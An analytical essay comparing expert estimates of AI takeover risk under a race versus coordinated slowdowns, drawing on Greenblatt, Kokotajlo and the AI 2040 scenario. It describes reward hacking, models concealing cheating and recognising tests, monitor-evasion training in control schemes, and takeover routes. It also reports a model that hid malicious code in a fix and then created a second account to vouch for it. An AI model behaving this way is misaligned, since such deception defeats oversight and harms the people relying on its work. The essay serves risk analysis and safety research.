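# Estimates of AI misalignment risk with and without a race

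## What is being compared: a race, its alternatives and the catastrophe

Researchers, forecasters and the heads of AI companies have estimated the probability that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. One worry behind these estimates is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Many people who make such estimates give a single probability, but some give two, one for a world in which companies or states race to build the most capable systems and another for a world in which they coordinate or hold back. The difference between the two is a natural first guess at how much an agreement to slow down would reduce the risk.

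In a July 2026 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said that under current conditions, AI systems are more likely than not to turn on humanity. The summary published with the interview also attributes to him a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe if the United States and China adopt the verified slowdown that his team proposes in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The two estimates don't conflict, because they assume different conditions. They also cover different events, since AI systems could turn on people and fail, and a total catastrophe could come from a war that no AI system had sought.

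### The catastrophe

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, call a system aligned, roughly, if it acts as its users or designers intend. A system can be misaligned without being malicious or conscious. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, trace the problem to how developers train these systems. Developers reward behaviour that is a proxy for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. Rewards also shape a system's behaviour without determining the goal behind it, so many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training but different behaviour in use. Testing does not establish which goal a system has acquired, because frontier systems can frequently tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

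AI takeover means that misaligned systems gain lasting power over humanity, whether or not people die. The usual argument that misalignment could lead to takeover is that power, resources and continued operation help with almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goals has reason to seek them. Rendall and colleagues treat takeover as a serious possibility but say its likelihood remains controversial.

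P(doom), the informal name for a person's stated probability of catastrophe from AI, is a looser quantity. One speaker means human extinction and another means takeover, or any disaster in which AI plays a large part. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set the bar for a catastrophe at 100 million deaths or something of comparable moral weight, and they list five routes to it. Only takeover by misaligned AI requires misalignment. The other four could happen even if every system did what its developers wanted:

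- whoever controls the AI uses it to dominate everyone else;
- a state that fears falling behind starts a preventive war;
- rapid disruptions pile up until societies cannot absorb them;
- competition leads people to hand over power to AI systems bit by bit.

One route may even become more likely as another becomes less likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that learning that misaligned takeover is unrealistic could raise the probability of misuse, presumably because an AI system that reliably obeys is a better tool for a would-be dictator. A race can therefore affect a p(doom) that covers all five routes quite differently from an estimate for takeover alone. An agreement might make war much less likely but do little about misalignment, or the reverse.

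### The race

In a race, rival companies or states develop AI faster or spend less on safety than they otherwise would, because each fears being overtaken. A developer with no competitors can also hurry, but that is not a race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a narrower definition, under which an actor is racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it makes its decisions about AI mainly to get there before others. They define AGI as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. In 2025 they argued that no such race had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, staff still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers were releasing many frontier models for anyone to download. A year later, Rendall and colleagues still found it far from clear that the United States and China were racing,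 citing the US decision to let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Kokotajlo, by contrast, describes companies that are already racing each other.

Part of this disagreement is about what "race" means, because rivalry among American companies can meet the broad definition whatever Beijing does. The disagreement still affects how to read an estimate of "the risk if things go on as they are". For Kokotajlo, this is the risk during a race. Someone who thinks the race between states hasn't started would read it as the risk under milder conditions, and would expect a real race to be riskier.

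### Three alternatives

A verified agreement binds the rivals to limits on speed and lets each side check the other. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes one in detail, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040. They ban the rapid self-improvement that could follow once AI systems do AI research, and they open the work of their training data centres to public view. They also arrange that if the deal collapses, computing capacity built after it was made will be destroyed, so that a renewed race would not start from a larger stock of chips.

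How well an agreement would work depends largely on whether compliance could be checked. According to the summary of the 80,000 Hours interview, about 99% of the relevant computing capacity sits in large data centres that states could declare. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that states would accept the monitoring required, and they expect better algorithms to let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. If they are right, an agreement would delay superintelligence by years, and its effect on risk would depend on how people used that time.

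In a unilateral slowdown, one company or country slows while its rivals remain free to continue. The standard worry is that someone less careful will then determine the future. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. If neither side races, each gets 3 units of value. If both race, each gets 2. A side that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. They then lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, to reflect the added risk of catastrophe, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because being first may not bring lasting dominance. The numbers only rank the outcomes, and in the new ranking a side no longer gains by racing if its rival holds back. If its rival races, holding back is still worse, at 0 against 1.

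The case for slowing first therefore depends heavily on how the rival reacts. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that refraining from racing makes opponents substantially less likely to race, and that racing may persuade them they have no choice but to do the same. Kokotajlo has moved towards a similar position and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then ask China to match it. According to the interview's summary, Chinese progress largely relies on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. If he is wrong about that, a less cautious developer could take the lead, and the slowdown might not reduce the risk.

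A front-runner could also race until it is ahead and then use its lead time for safety work. Lead time is how long it could pause before its nearest rival caught up. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a prominent advocate of American primacy in AI, argued that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it on extra alignment work at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack before that moment came, and that a government which had won the lead might not want to use it for safety. Kokotajlo's team calls a related plan "burn the lead". Kokotajlo thinks it would yield a few months at most and doubts that would be enough.

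Spending a lead is hard to classify when collecting estimates. The front-runner gets its lead by racing and then gives part of it up, so one forecaster could count this as a race and another as a slowdown.

### How a race is said to raise the risk

A race raises the risk most plainly by leaving less time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suppose that racing doubles the speed of development. Systems at each level of capability are then replaced in half the time, so researchers have half as long to study them or use them for safety work, and they know less when the next level arrives. Spending on safety also falls, as competition draws human staff and AI labour towards making systems more capable. Rivals share fewer findings, because openness helps competitors, and joint research between American and Chinese scientists becomes harder. Finally, a race makes developers less willing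 to stop after a warning, and a test that reveals a dangerous system has little value if its developer believes it must continue.

Advocates of racing reply that alignment research may depend on having capable systems to study and to use as researchers, in which case slowing AI also slows the work that would make it safe. The doubling argument is a partial answer, because it concerns the time spent at each level of capability rather than the calendar date. It also implies that delay is worth more once useful systems exist. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that how much safety work would be enough is unknown. Their argument gives the direction of racing's effect on risk, but the size of that effect has to be estimated in another way, usually by judgement.

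### What a single figure leaves open

Write C for the catastrophe and P(C | race) for its probability given that there is a race. If "race" and "no race" between them cover every possibility, then:

P(C) = P(C | race) × P(race) + P(C | no race) × P(no race)

A headline p(doom) averages the risk with a race and the risk without one, weighted by how likely each case is. A forecaster who says 25% may think a race is 80% likely and put the risk at 30% with a race and 5% without one, since 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.25. Or she may put the risk at 25% in either case. If the chance of a race fell from 80% to 40%, her headline figure would drop to 15% under the first set of beliefs and stay at 25% under the second. People with these two sets of beliefs would disagree about much of AI policy even though they give the same p(doom).

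Very different values in the formula can produce the same headline estimate. If a race is 80% likely and the headline estimate is 25%, the risk given a race must be between about 6% and 31%, but the risk without a race could be anything from 0% to 100%, because it carries only a fifth of the weight. "No race" also covers more than one scenario. Someone who expects a 5% risk under a verified agreement and a 25% risk under a unilateral slowdown, and thinks the two equally likely if there is no race, will report a 15% risk without a race, which is not their estimate for either scenario.

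### A conditional probability is not an effect

Asking for both conditional probabilities removes that ambiguity but does not show what coordination would achieve. P(C | agreement) is the probability of C in worlds where an agreement happens, and those worlds probably differ from the rest in other ways. In *AI 2040*, for example, the deal comes after a presidential election in which AI is the leading issue. Voters that worried about AI might have won stricter safety rules even without a deal.

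A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose governments are cautious in 30% of possible worlds and incautious in the other 70%. The risk of catastrophe is 10% under cautious governments and 50% under incautious ones, whether or not they coordinate. Cautious governments coordinate 80% of the time and incautious ones 10% of the time.

| Governments | Risk | Share of all worlds, with coordination | Share of all worlds, without coordination |
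|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10% | 24% | 6% |
| Incautious | 50% | 7% | 63% |

Coordination occurs in 31% of all worlds. The risk there is (0.24 × 0.10 + 0.07 × 0.50) / 0.31, or about 19%. In the remaining 69% it is (0.06 × 0.10 + 0.63 × 0.50) / 0.69, or about 47%. A forecaster who understood this imaginary situation perfectly would correctly report 19% with coordination and 47% without it. Yet imposing coordination on every world would leave the overall risk at 38%, because the gap comes entirely from the kind of government that coordinates.

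The same selection also exaggerates a real effect. If coordination halves the risk under either kind of government, the conditional figures become roughly 10% with coordination and 47% without it. That looks like a fivefold reduction, but imposing coordination everywhere would cut the overall risk from about 35% to 19%. Statisticians write the risk under imposed coordination as P(C | do(coordination)) to distinguish it from P(C | coordination). A government deciding whether to seek an agreement needs the first quantity, but a forecaster asked about "a world with an agreement" may well give the second.

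The bias can also run in the opposite direction if governments coordinate because something has already gone wrong. Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which participants play the roles of governments, companies and AI systems in a crisis. He recalls about four that ended with an international agreement to shut down most AI development, made because a rogue AI was already loose on the internet. Such agreements happen in unusually dangerous worlds, so the risk given an agreement would look high even if the agreement reduced it a great deal.

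One remedy is to stipulate the agreement instead of waiting for it to arise. In about ten of the 100 exercises, his team told the players at the outset that the United States and China had informally settled on something like the *AI 2040* plan. He reports that outcomes were much better on average, though misaligned AI still took over in roughly two games. This design comes closer to isolating the agreement's effect. But about ten games run by the team that wrote the plan are weak evidence, and a player who hears that his government wants a deal may play it as cautious in everything else too.

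## Greenblatt's takeover risk at five levels of political will

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks five possible situations by political will, meaning how much governments and companies are ready to give up to reduce the risk of AI takeover. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the technical AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the risk of takeover at 7% in Plan A, the situation with the most political will, and at 75% in Plan E, the one with the least.

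Greenblatt's risk estimates are conditional on the amount of political will, not on whether there is a race. They therefore distinguish cases, such as a lead secured by a government and a lead that a company happens to have, that would be merged if there were only two estimates, one with a race and one without. The scale of political will also doesn't define where a race begins.

### The five plans

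Plan A is the only one of the five plans that depends on strong international cooperation between rivals. It allows about ten years for heavy investment in safety and for a slow, controlled takeoff, the period in which AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for concentrated safety work. It could get this lead by speeding up its own developers, protecting their secrets or holding foreign developers back. Each method would affect the race differently, even if the resulting lead were the same length.

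Plan C relies on the leading AI company using its lead of two to nine months to work on misalignment. The aim is to quickly hand off the work of making later AI systems safe to AI systems that people have decided to trust. Greenblatt expected that this handoff might be crude.

Plan D has very little institutional support. A small team inside a company gets limited computing power, tries to get useful safety research from the company's AI systems, and prepares for a handoff that has a plausible chance of being safe. In Plan E almost nobody makes a dedicated effort on safety. With no safety programme to improve, the task is to build political will and get out of Plan E.

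The AI Futures Project later reused the letters A to D in *AI 2040* with partly different meanings, so an estimate for a letter in one scheme does not apply to the same letter in the other.

### What extra time is worth

A lead of a few months matters more if AI is improving quickly when the developer uses that lead. In an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Ryan Greenblatt*, 2026), Greenblatt said he expected AI to fully automate AI research in about 2030 or 2031. His median estimate was that one year would then bring as much progress as four or five years do now. He thought AI that could beat humans at any job would probably follow within a year of full automation.

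If the dangerous period would take 12 months with nobody slowing down, Plan C's lead would extend it to between 14 and 21 months. Plan B's lead would extend it to between two and four years, and Plan A would extend it to about a decade. These figures assume that the developer uses the whole lead at the right moment. That moment would be hard to recognise from inside a company where AI systems were doing most of the research.

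Greenblatt explained part of the value of going slower in an interview with Rob Wiblin, *the 4 most likely ways for AI to take over*, recorded in February 2025. Even if developers fail to align their systems, they may be able to control them, by which he means stopping them from doing serious harm even if they want to. He thought this very plausible if the initial automation were slowed somewhat, and perhaps possible at full speed. He was much more sceptical about controlling far more capable systems that were all coherently misaligned. By then the staff could no longer follow the work, and the systems might use the company's computing power without supervision or tamper with the training of their successors. On this account, delay is most useful while control still works, because people can then get useful safety research out of systems they don't trust.

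He was also very unsure how fast progress would be. His median guess in early 2025 was that automation would speed up progress about twentyfold for some months or years, but his 25th percentile was progress "just barely faster" than before. He described this as extrapolating from a poorly understood regime to a wildly different one. If progress hardly accelerated, a company in Plan C or D would have extra time without anyone arranging it. A single risk figure for a plan averages over slow and fast cases, so the risk in a particular case could be much higher or lower.

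### Why low effort might mean high risk

In the 2026 interview, Greenblatt also described how misalignment could lead to takeover. The scenario starts with reward hacking, in which AI systems collect reward in unintended ways. Companies find some of the cheating and train against it. This makes the systems more useful, but it also rewards any cheating that the detectors miss. As AI systems take on more of the company's work, people discover problems later, and training favours systems that can make bad work look good for longer and under closer scrutiny. Eventually, systems with this habit run much of the company and the economy. Greenblatt presented this as one route and said it did not account for all of the probability of takeover.

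According to the summary published with the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, rivalry between the United States and China may prevent a pause long enough to fix reward hacking, even after a severe warning. Reward hacking itself would arise even without a race.

Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, doubted that training against cheating mainly teaches concealment. Parents punish children for stealing biscuits, and most grow up with decent values instead of waiting for a chance to steal everything. Developers can also test an AI system in far more situations than a parent can test a child. Patel pointed to Anthropic's alignment audits, in which models had generally become less willing to misbehave as the company did more reinforcement learning, though not with every release.

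Greenblatt replied that children start with social instincts that evolution gave them, and that AI systems go through much more training that could reward very specific ways of cheating. He also suspected that the models recognised most of the audits as tests. He still counted better scores as evidence of improvement. He could also imagine systems that were well aligned when they took over AI research and then made their successors even better aligned.

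This dispute matters most for Plan E. If companies fix cheating because it makes their products worse, commercial pressure reduces the risk somewhat even when nobody makes a special effort on safety. Someone who agreed with Patel might accept 7% for Plan A but put Plan E at 30%. More political will would then lower the risk by 23 percentage points, about a third of the reduction Greenblatt's figures imply, even if they agreed with Greenblatt about how well international cooperation would work.

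### The drop from 75% to 7%

Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk range from 7% in Plan A to 75% in Plan E, a difference of 68 percentage points and a ratio of almost 11. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), so the odds of takeover are 0.07/0.93, or about 0.075, in Plan A and 0.75/0.25 = 3 in Plan E. The odds ratio is therefore about 40. Odds ratios help compare forecasters who start from different levels of worry. A drop from 20% to 0.6% would also give an odds ratio of about 40, although it is a drop of only 19 points.

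The choice of measure also affects which part of the scale looks most important. If each of the four steps from E to A divided the odds by the same amount, about 2.5, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, then to 32%, 16% and 7%. The three middle values are hypothetical, not Greenblatt's. The two steps from E to C would remove 43 percentage points and the two from C to A would remove 25, even though all four reduce the odds by the same factor. A large percentage-point drop near E therefore partly reflects the high starting risk.

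None of these measures isolates the effect of racing. Between Plan E and Plan A, the time available changes, but so do the number of people working on safety and the computing power they get. Leaders who care more would presumably also protect their models better against theft and be readier to stop when a test goes badly. Plan D differs from Plan E in having a small safety team with some resources. A company could add that team without slowing down, so any risk the team removes is a benefit of safety work done during the race. Going from Plan B to Plan A comes closer to showing what cooperation adds, but the governments in Plan A are probably also more worried about takeover.

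The scheme omits two futures that would help to separate these effects. In one, a company has excellent security, a large safety budget and leaders who take the problem seriously, but no lead over its competitors. In the other, governments agree to a ten-year slowdown because they fear unemployment or war, and the companies still neglect misalignment. If the careful company with no lead faced a hypothetical 25% risk, Plan A's cooperation and time would lower that risk by 18 points, to 7%. The other 50 points of the drop from Plan E would come from the company's own conduct. Attributing a share of the 68 points to racing requires some comparison of this kind.

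Changing everything together is defensible because in practice the same leaders decide about time, money and security, so a campaign that makes them take the risk of takeover more seriously may improve all three at once. Someone planning such a campaign needs to know the combined effect. But a diplomat whose government's level of concern is already fixed needs to know what an agreement would add, and the gap between 75% and 7% greatly overstates that if the government already supports serious safety work.

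*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a modelling paper, makes a narrower comparison, with and without one kind of regulation, using a worked example from the AI Futures Project. In the example, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% at full speed to about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The 75% matches Greenblatt's figure for Plan E, but this is weak support for his estimate because he worked on *AI 2040* with the AI Futures Project, and the paper treats the numbers as inputs to a scenario.

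The meaning of Plan A's 7% also depends on whether it allows for the cooperation breaking down. Suppose the risk is 7% if an agreement lasts ten years, but the agreement has a one-in-five chance of collapsing, which would raise the risk to 35%. The overall risk after signing would then be 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 35%, or 12.6%. If Greenblatt's 7% already includes failed agreements, the risk under a lasting one must be below 7%.

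### From five plans to one overall figure

In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a conversation with his Redwood colleague Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt put the unconditional probability of misaligned AI takeover at about 35%. The mixture formula for a headline estimate works for five cases as well as for two, so the average risk across the five plans, weighted by how likely each plan is, should be about 35%.

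The overall figure limits how likely the extreme plans can be, provided that Greenblatt's views had not changed between the two statements. Let e be the probability of Plan E, and suppose the risk in every other plan is at least 7%. Then:

0.35 ≥ 0.75e + 0.07(1 − e)

This gives e ≤ 0.28/0.68, so Plan E can be at most about 41% likely. It would reach that limit only if every other possibility were as safe as Plan A. Someone who believes both figures must therefore think that at least some dedicated effort is more likely than not.

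The same method gives a fairer comparison for Plan A, against the range of likely alternatives instead of only the worst one. If Plan A has a 5% chance of happening, the average risk across the other four must be (0.35 − 0.05 × 0.07)/0.95, or about 36%. If it has a 10% chance, the average is about 38%. The risk is therefore 7% with Plan A and 36–38% without it, which is a little over five times as high. The odds ratio is about 8, compared with 40 for the pair of 7% and 75%. This comparison still combines the effect of cooperation with everything else that changes, and Plan B need not involve an ordinary race.

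Shlegeris and Greenblatt also discussed a broader estimate of a roughly 50% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong during the development of AI. Greenblatt said this included the 35% for takeover, and he named authoritarian takeovers and other power grabs among the additional dangers. He excluded cases where AI systems take over but turn out to be fairly reasonable, and cases where power becomes concentrated but later disperses or ends up in acceptable hands. The figures for the five plans cover only AI takeover, so they don't show how the plans would affect the other dangers. Plan B could well make some of them more likely, because a lead of several years would give a government a better opportunity to seize power as well as more time for safety work.

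### Why he favours Plans C and D

Greenblatt concluded from the probability and risk of each plan that most effort should go into advancing Plans C and D. He emphasised the staff and leaders of AI companies, who can do much of this without waiting for a treaty or a new law.

The value of safety work within a plan depends on how likely the plan is, how much risk remains in it and how much of that risk the work would remove. If Plan A is 5% likely and carries a 7% risk of takeover, it adds 0.35 percentage points to the overall risk, and research that helped only in Plan A could remove no more than that. Suppose, for illustration, that Plans C and D are together 60% likely and carry an average risk of 35%. They would then add 21 points, and research that removed a tenth of that risk would lower the overall risk by 2.1 points, six times as much as perfect success in Plan A.

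Plan E carries a higher risk, but technical research is less useful there because hardly anyone will apply it. A team in Plan D can at least ask for more computing power, and the head of a leading company can decide to spend several months of its lead. These decisions are much smaller than an international agreement and need far fewer people to agree.

Campaigning could also reduce the risk by making Plan A more likely. If Plan A's probability rose by one point and the other plans became less likely in proportion, the overall risk would fall by about 0.3 points (0.01 times the difference between 36% and 7%). A campaign would have to raise the chance of Plan A from 5% to about 12% to match the 2.1 points from research in Plans C and D. The choice between campaigning and research therefore depends heavily on how far campaigners can shift governments and how far researchers can reduce the risk,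 neither of which can be determined from the takeover probabilities alone.

Greenblatt's later comments also give some support to campaigning for cooperation. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes him on the Plan A described in *AI 2040*, which he called a good plan that was unlikely to happen but worth pushing for. He thought it would still be useful if governments carried out only part of it, and that verification and very strong transparency would help a lot by themselves. If he is right, a failed campaign for a full agreement could still leave companies under closer scrutiny. The one-point calculation leaves out this benefit because it counts only cases where Plan A happens.

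### Disagreement and later changes

Several of the reactions to *AI 2040* that thezvi collected also challenge assumptions behind Greenblatt's figures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates halting superintelligence development, expects people who use AI systems to work on alignment to converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion would probably be to back off, and that people would be unlikely to listen. If he is right, ten more years might make developers more confident without making their systems much safer, and 7% would be too low. Soares still sees some value in attempting the plan, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop.

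The journalist Timothy B. Lee, by contrast, rejects the idea that superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and finds the whole scenario implausible. On his view, even careless developers would be less likely to lose control of the world, so 75% looks much too high. This disagreement is largely about how much power intelligence gives, so more safety research in Greenblatt's five plans would not by itself resolve it.

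Greenblatt came second out of 413 entries in a contest to forecast AI developments in 2025. That is a reason to take his expectations about technical progress seriously, but it is weaker evidence about his takeover estimates, since nobody has observed a takeover. The five figures would also be very difficult to score, because at most one level of political will can prevail at the decisive time, and the outcome at that level would reveal little about what would have happened at the other four.

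Greenblatt's overall estimate may have risen slightly by August 2026. The summary of the Dwarkesh Podcast interview puts the risk of some form of AI takeover by 2040 at roughly 35–40%. His earlier estimate of 35% had no deadline, so it also covered takeovers after 2040. If both figures refer to the same kind of event, the later one implies a risk of at least 35–40% with no deadline. However, the difference is small enough to be rounding, and "some form of AI takeover" may cover more cases than the earlier estimate did.

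Some of the evidence had become more worrying in the meantime. After the frequent cheating of early 2025 models, Greenblatt had expected misbehaviour to become rarer but the worst cases to become more serious. He said this was roughly what he saw, except for a recent spike he had not predicted. One of his examples came from a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. As he understood it, Anthropic's model Mythos offered a public software project a fix that concealed malicious code, and when the project's maintainer objected, the model created a second account to vouch for the change.

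The overall estimate could rise because of evidence like this, which would raise the estimated risk of takeover under each plan. It could also rise because of a loss of political will, which would make the riskier plans more likely.

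## Kokotajlo's figures for a race and for a US–China agreement

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, gives estimates for particular US government policies, whereas Greenblatt gave his for levels of political will. The policies come from *AI 2040*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Greenblatt and four colleagues published in July 2026. Its Plan A is a verified agreement with China, and the AI Futures Project called it plausible enough to aim for when announcing the scenario. The scenario also sketches four alternatives, and its authors have estimated the risk of AI takeover under Plan A and three of the alternatives.

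### Plans A, B, C, D and S

In the scenario, a newly elected president has to choose a policy in 2029, shortly before AI systems would automate AI research. The letters have different meanings in the scheme that Greenblatt published in 2025.

Under Plan D (for "default" or "do nothing"), American companies keep racing each other and China while putting AI systems in charge of research, weapons and factories. Under Plan C, the United States uses its lead to work on safety, but it slows AI development by a few months at most because it still intends to finish ahead of China. Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese AI projects to lengthen the US lead. Plan S stops companies from creating new AI models but leaves the existing ones in use.

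Under Plan A, training stops for about six months in 2029 while the two countries set up verification. It resumes at a cautious pace and stops again in the mid-2030s, when AI systems match the best human experts in every field. Developers go on to superintelligence only after solving the remaining alignment problems. In the story, this happens by 2040, but the halt could last longer.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the United States and China also negotiate in the team's sketches of Plans B, C and D. Those talks fail because the United States won't let China check American compliance. Plan A therefore differs from the others more in verification than in the two countries' willingness to talk.

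### What Kokotajlo said in July 2026

80,000 Hours recorded the interview on 27 and 28 July 2026. When discussing a race, Kokotajlo compared AI with nuclear weapons. He said a country's own warheads are extremely unlikely to go off by accident, but its AI systems could well turn on it, which he thought was "more likely than not under current conditions". If companies develop AI at full speed, he expects them to rely on a type of AI that another AI invented a week earlier, building on a type that people already didn't understand. Staff would depend on the systems' own explanations of their work.

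He gave the 15% figure while discussing concentration of power and the social upheaval that Plan A would bring. "I think we say something like 15% chance of total catastrophe", he said, adding that different people have different answers. He seems to have been recalling a number from his team's published material, and he did not define "total catastrophe".

The two statements concern different events, so they don't estimate the same risk with and without a race. The first also covers more than a race, because "current conditions" could still lead to any of the five plans, including Plan A.

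Kokotajlo also said that the authors' estimates of the chance that governments adopt Plan A, "or something like it", range from about 5% to 20%. He described these as quick guesses. He thought any major deal with China was unlikely and that companies would probably resist publishing their research, as Plan A requires.

### The co-authors' estimates for each plan

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2040* with five others, gives more comparable figures in a supplement to it. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), an article for a Japanese consultancy, reports them second-hand. The article was produced partly with AI, and Hamamoto has already corrected the first version, which gave 42% as the team's estimate of the chance that Plan A would succeed. The figure is Lifland's estimate of the chance of a great future if governments try Plan A.

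| Plan | Length of takeoff | Risk of misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | about 6 years | 28% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 55% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: spend the lead | about 1.1 years | 60% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | about 1 year | 75% | 10% | 25–50% |

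The last column gives the range across five of the authors, and the other figures are Lifland's medians. He estimated the chance of avoiding takeover, so the risks here are 100% minus his numbers. Takeoff is the period from AI that automates coding to AI capable of taking over. Plan C+ is a variant in which the United States regulates its own companies without sabotaging China's.

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise values but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. The 3–15% for Plan A is a little lower than the range Kokotajlo gave in the interview. He may have had a broader set of agreements in mind, or the authors may have revised their numbers, since they were still updating the supplements in September.

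In Lifland's estimates, an agreement lowers the risk of takeover from 75% to 28%, a drop of 47 percentage points and an odds ratio of about 8. The United States could achieve 20 points of this drop alone by moving from Plan D to Plan C+. Moving from Plan C+ to Plan A removes the other 27. This is relevant to Kokotajlo's newer view that the United States should regulate first and then ask China to match it. If China refused, the United States would be in something like Plan C+, where the risk is roughly twice that of Plan A but well below that of a race.

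As with Greenblatt's five plans, extra time alone is unlikely to explain the differences. Lifland puts Plan C's risk 15 points lower than Plan D's, though its takeoff is only about five weeks longer. Plan A's takeoff is six times as long as Plan D's, but its safety work also gets a million researcher-years of human labour instead of 200, and 200,000 times as much computing power. Most of those resources presumably come from public research, richer governments and a large population of AI workers, and a treaty on the speed of AI development would not guarantee any of these.

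Lifland's estimates also assume that governments attempt each plan from early 2029. Kokotajlo gives even odds that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. On that timeline, negotiators could easily start too late to get the agreement Lifland had in mind.

### Why the authors disagree

Hamamoto also reports individual authors' estimates of the risk of misaligned takeover. These range from 45% (Greenblatt) to 90% (Kokotajlo) under Plan D, and from 19% to 30% under Plan A.

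The 90% figure is better than "more likely than not" for comparison with a figure for Plan A, because it concerns one plan and one event. If Kokotajlo's figure for Plan A is within the authors' range, he thinks an agreement would lower the risk by 60 to 71 percentage points, an odds ratio of 21 to 38. On the same assumption, Greenblatt thinks it would lower the risk by only 15 to 26 points, an odds ratio of 2 to 3.5. Kokotajlo and Greenblatt recommend the same plan and roughly agree about how dangerous it is, so they disagree mainly about the danger of the race.

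That disagreement extends to Plan C. For the version in the scenario, Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, the lead author, put the risk of takeover at roughly 70%. Lifland and Romeo Dean put it at about 50%, Brendan Halstead at about a third and Greenblatt at about 20%. Greenblatt's figure is as low as the authors' estimates for Plan A, so he may think that a company that uses a few months well could reduce misalignment risk nearly as much as an international agreement. The two sets of numbers may rest on different assumptions, since the 20% is for one written story and the Plan A estimates may allow for clumsier versions of that plan. But that view would fit his 2025 advice to work mainly on making the less ambitious plans safer.

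The estimates for Plan A are also hard to reconcile with the 15%. Every author puts the risk of takeover at 19% or more, so if every takeover were a total catastrophe, the risk of total catastrophe would be at least 19%. Kokotajlo may be leaving out takeovers that people survive in tolerable conditions. He may also have been thinking of an agreement that governments carry out well, or have misremembered the number. The takeover figures are safer for comparing a race with an agreement.

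Hamamoto says Kokotajlo has also cited an older figure of 70% in interviews. People quote it as a general p(doom) that isn't tied to any plan. It is separate from his 70% for takeover under Plan C, and comparing it with the 15% would not measure what an agreement would achieve.

### How Plan A is supposed to reduce the risk

Kokotajlo does not expect ten years of human research to solve alignment. He hopes instead that people can first build trustworthy AI researchers, and he described to 80,000 Hours how that might happen.

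Developers begin by assuming that their systems are misaligned. AI systems from several companies monitor every system as it works. Other teams train AI to get past the monitors, then fix the weaknesses they find. Kokotajlo thinks this can work for AI at about human level, because a human expert can still judge whether its work is acceptable.

The developers then use the time to change how they train their models. Some of today's training tasks, for example, have no honest solution, so a model gets rewarded only if it cheats. Companies try to remove such tasks, but in a race they have more urgent things to do. The developers may also have to turn down more efficient designs. Current systems do much of their reasoning in text that people can read. Kokotajlo supposed that a system that reasoned in an internal code might be five times as efficient, and a company that refused to build one would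 fall behind in a race.

Kokotajlo is optimistic that a couple of years of well-funded work could produce expert-level systems that are honest and cooperative, though not guaranteed to be so in every situation. Perhaps a billion copies, thinking at 100 times human speed, would then look for alignment methods that also work for superintelligence. He thinks they could plausibly succeed within a few years.

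The weak point is the first generation of trusted systems. If they only appear honest, the people running the project will hand the remaining research to AI with different goals. Kokotajlo said the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects the plan to fail because decision-makers will approve systems that only seem aligned. He also thinks this is the most likely way for Plan A to fail, especially in the early years, when regulators have the least experience. But he and the institute differ over how likely regulators are to catch the mistake, which nobody can yet measure.

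### What happened in the tabletop exercises

Most of the team's roughly 100 tabletop exercises begin a few months before the automation of AI research. Players act as they think their government, company or AI system would, and six or seven turns cover about a year. Usually the United States and China race, the companies race each other, and the president struggles with the companies for control. By the end the AI systems are improving themselves and could easily take over if they were misaligned.

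The person playing the AI decides whether the systems are aligned. If they are, the game turns into a contest among humans for power, and if they aren't, it often ends in takeover. The frequency of takeovers therefore depends heavily on what the AI players already believe. If they all thought that a race produced misaligned systems 80% of the time and chose accordingly, about 80% of races in the game would produce misaligned systems, and nobody would have learned anything about alignment.

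The ten or so exercises that began with an informal agreement went much better on average, with two ending in takeover. But a player who thinks slower development makes alignment easier will be more willing to play the AI as aligned. Even if the games were fair trials, two takeovers in ten would be compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 56%, at the 95% confidence level. The two takeovers therefore don't confirm Kokotajlo's 15% figure.

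The organisers of these games assume the hardest diplomatic step, so the results provide no evidence for the 5–20% chance of getting an agreement. The other games are not independent support for the team's picture of a race either, because the team ran some of them while writing *AI 2027*, its earlier scenario.

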